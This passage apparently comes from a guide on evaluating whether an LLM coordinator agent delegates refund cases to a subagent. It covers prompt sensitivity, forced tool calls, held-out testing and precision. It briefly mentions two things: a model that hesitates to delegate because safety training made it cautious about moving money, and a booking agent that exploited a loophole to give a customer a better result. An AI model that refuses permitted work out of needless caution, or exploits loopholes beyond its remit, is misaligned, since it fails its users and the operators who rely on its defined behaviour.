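If the coordinator starts the refund subagent under some prompt, it can do so under that prompt. A failure to start it is much weaker evidence that the coordinator can't. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that failing to find a prompt that works doesn't show that none exists. Suppose the first model makes no calls in 200 refund cases with a certain prompt. The developer can be fairly confident that the model's call rate with that prompt is below about 1.5% ($3/200$), but this gives no upper limit for a different prompt.

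Small changes in wording often determine whether a model succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested models on simple tasks in families of four similar prompts, with six runs per prompt. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failing prompt, and the model solved the other three in every run. In one family, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant. A model that lacked the underlying ability would likely fail on several prompts in a family, so most of these failures probably came from something about the particular prompt. The shop should therefore try several wordings of its refund instruction before calling a failure an instruction-following limit.

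A required answer format can also hide a model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a test in the required format but assigns high probability to the right answer. A coordinator that writes its calls as text has a similar problem, because it has decided to delegate but can't express that in a form the software can read.

A rate of exactly zero is a strong reason to suspect the setup. Anthropic writes that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. The model may be unable to do it, but the developer should first check that the subagent was available and that someone following the instructions could have passed.

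Forced calls have a different limitation, because they remove the decision the developer is trying to test. *To Call or Not to Call* takes advantage of this by running each request in three ways: without the tool, with a forced call, and with the choice left to the model. The table shows scores for 500 requests to describe a person, product or other named entity, with web search as the tool. The last column is the score if the model had chosen the better of the first two options for each request.

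| Model | No tool | Forced call | Model's choice | Share of requests where it chose to call | Best choice each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Mistral never searched by itself, but forcing it to search clearly improved its answers. The forced runs don't explain why it never searched by itself. The model may tend to answer without searching, or a template or parser fault may have affected only the requests where it had a choice. Forcing GPT-5.5 to search made almost no difference on average, but its choice of when to search still matters, because searching on the right 39% of requests would have raised its score to 0.94. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because choosing the better of two results after the fact also picks up lucky answers.

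Even with good data, a low call rate can have several causes inside the model. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) lists three for a failed task: the model can't do it, it can but its safety training interferes, or it can but the prompt doesn't bring the ability out. The shop's coordinator might hesitate to delegate refunds because training has made it cautious about moving money. Testing it with the same instructions and a harmless subagent, such as one that checks delivery times, would help separate that caution from a general reluctance to delegate.

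If the calls are still missing after all this, the shop can conclude only that this version of the model, on this service, started the subagent in at most a certain share of cases under each prompt tried. That is enough to justify using another model or having code start the subagent, but not to conclude that the model can't delegate.

### Confirming the repair

The new description scored 89% on the conversations that the developer used while writing it, so part of the gain may not carry over to new conversations. The more versions a developer tries, the more likely the best one was just lucky. If ten descriptions all had a true recall of 62%, and the developer tested each on its own set of 200 conversations, the best of the ten would score about 67% on average.

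Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* explains that testing on held-out conversations guards against this. Newer conversations are a harder test. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, but the program kept only a third of its improvement on flights from the following year. The shop should therefore confirm its repair on conversations that took place after the developer finished the description.

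Suppose it collects another 200 refund cases and 200 others, and runs both descriptions on all of them:

| Measure | Old description | New description |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent started in refund cases | 122 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| Customer received the right amount | 114 of 200 | 151 of 200 |
| Subagent started in other cases | 8 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
| Average cost per conversation | €0.06 | €0.08 |

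Recall rises by 25 points, so nearly all of the original gain carries over. The coordinator started the subagent in 50 more cases, but only 37 more customers received the right amount. Some of the recovered cases evidently fail later, perhaps because the coordinator's brief leaves something out. The developer would have missed this by measuring only recall. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends separate tests for whether an agent selects the right tool, passes the right arguments and hands off to the right agent, which would help find where those 13 cases went wrong.

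Anthropic prefers to grade what an agent produced instead of the steps it took, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. In one example, a booking agent failed a test because it found a loophole that gave the customer a better result. For the shop, that means judging the repair by the refunded amount.

The six extra unneeded calls could be due to chance. Their effect on precision also depends on how common refund cases are. In the test, half of the conversations are refund cases, and the new description's precision is $172/186 \approx 92\%$. In the shop's normal traffic, about 30% are. Precision there would be

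$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.86}{0.3 \times 0.86 + 0.7 \times 0.07} \approx 84\%$$

so a balanced test makes unneeded calls look rarer than they will be in practice.

The developer can run each case three times to tell whether the remaining failures are largely random or confined to particular cases. With the new description, about 75% of refund cases end with the right amount. If every case has the same 75% chance of passing, only $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ of cases should pass all three runs. If three quarters of the cases always pass and the rest always fail, 75% will pass all three, and the developer can then read the failing conversations and look for what they have in common.

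When better wording isn't enough, a change to the system may do more. Wiedmann and colleagues tried to get agents to check their answers against reference data, but even the strongest instruction raised the share of runs with a check only from 19% to 22%. Adding a tool that scored the agent's answer against the correct one roughly tripled the share, whatever the prompt, though part of the increase came from counting calls to the tool as checks. In the shop, the equivalent would be having code start the refund subagent.

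After the repair, the failed conversations become a regression test, which Anthropic says should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. The shop should run it whenever it changes the prompt, the framework version or the provider, and especially before it changes the model. A model change is also a good time to retest the old description alongside the new one, since guidance written for one model can cause unneeded calls on the next.
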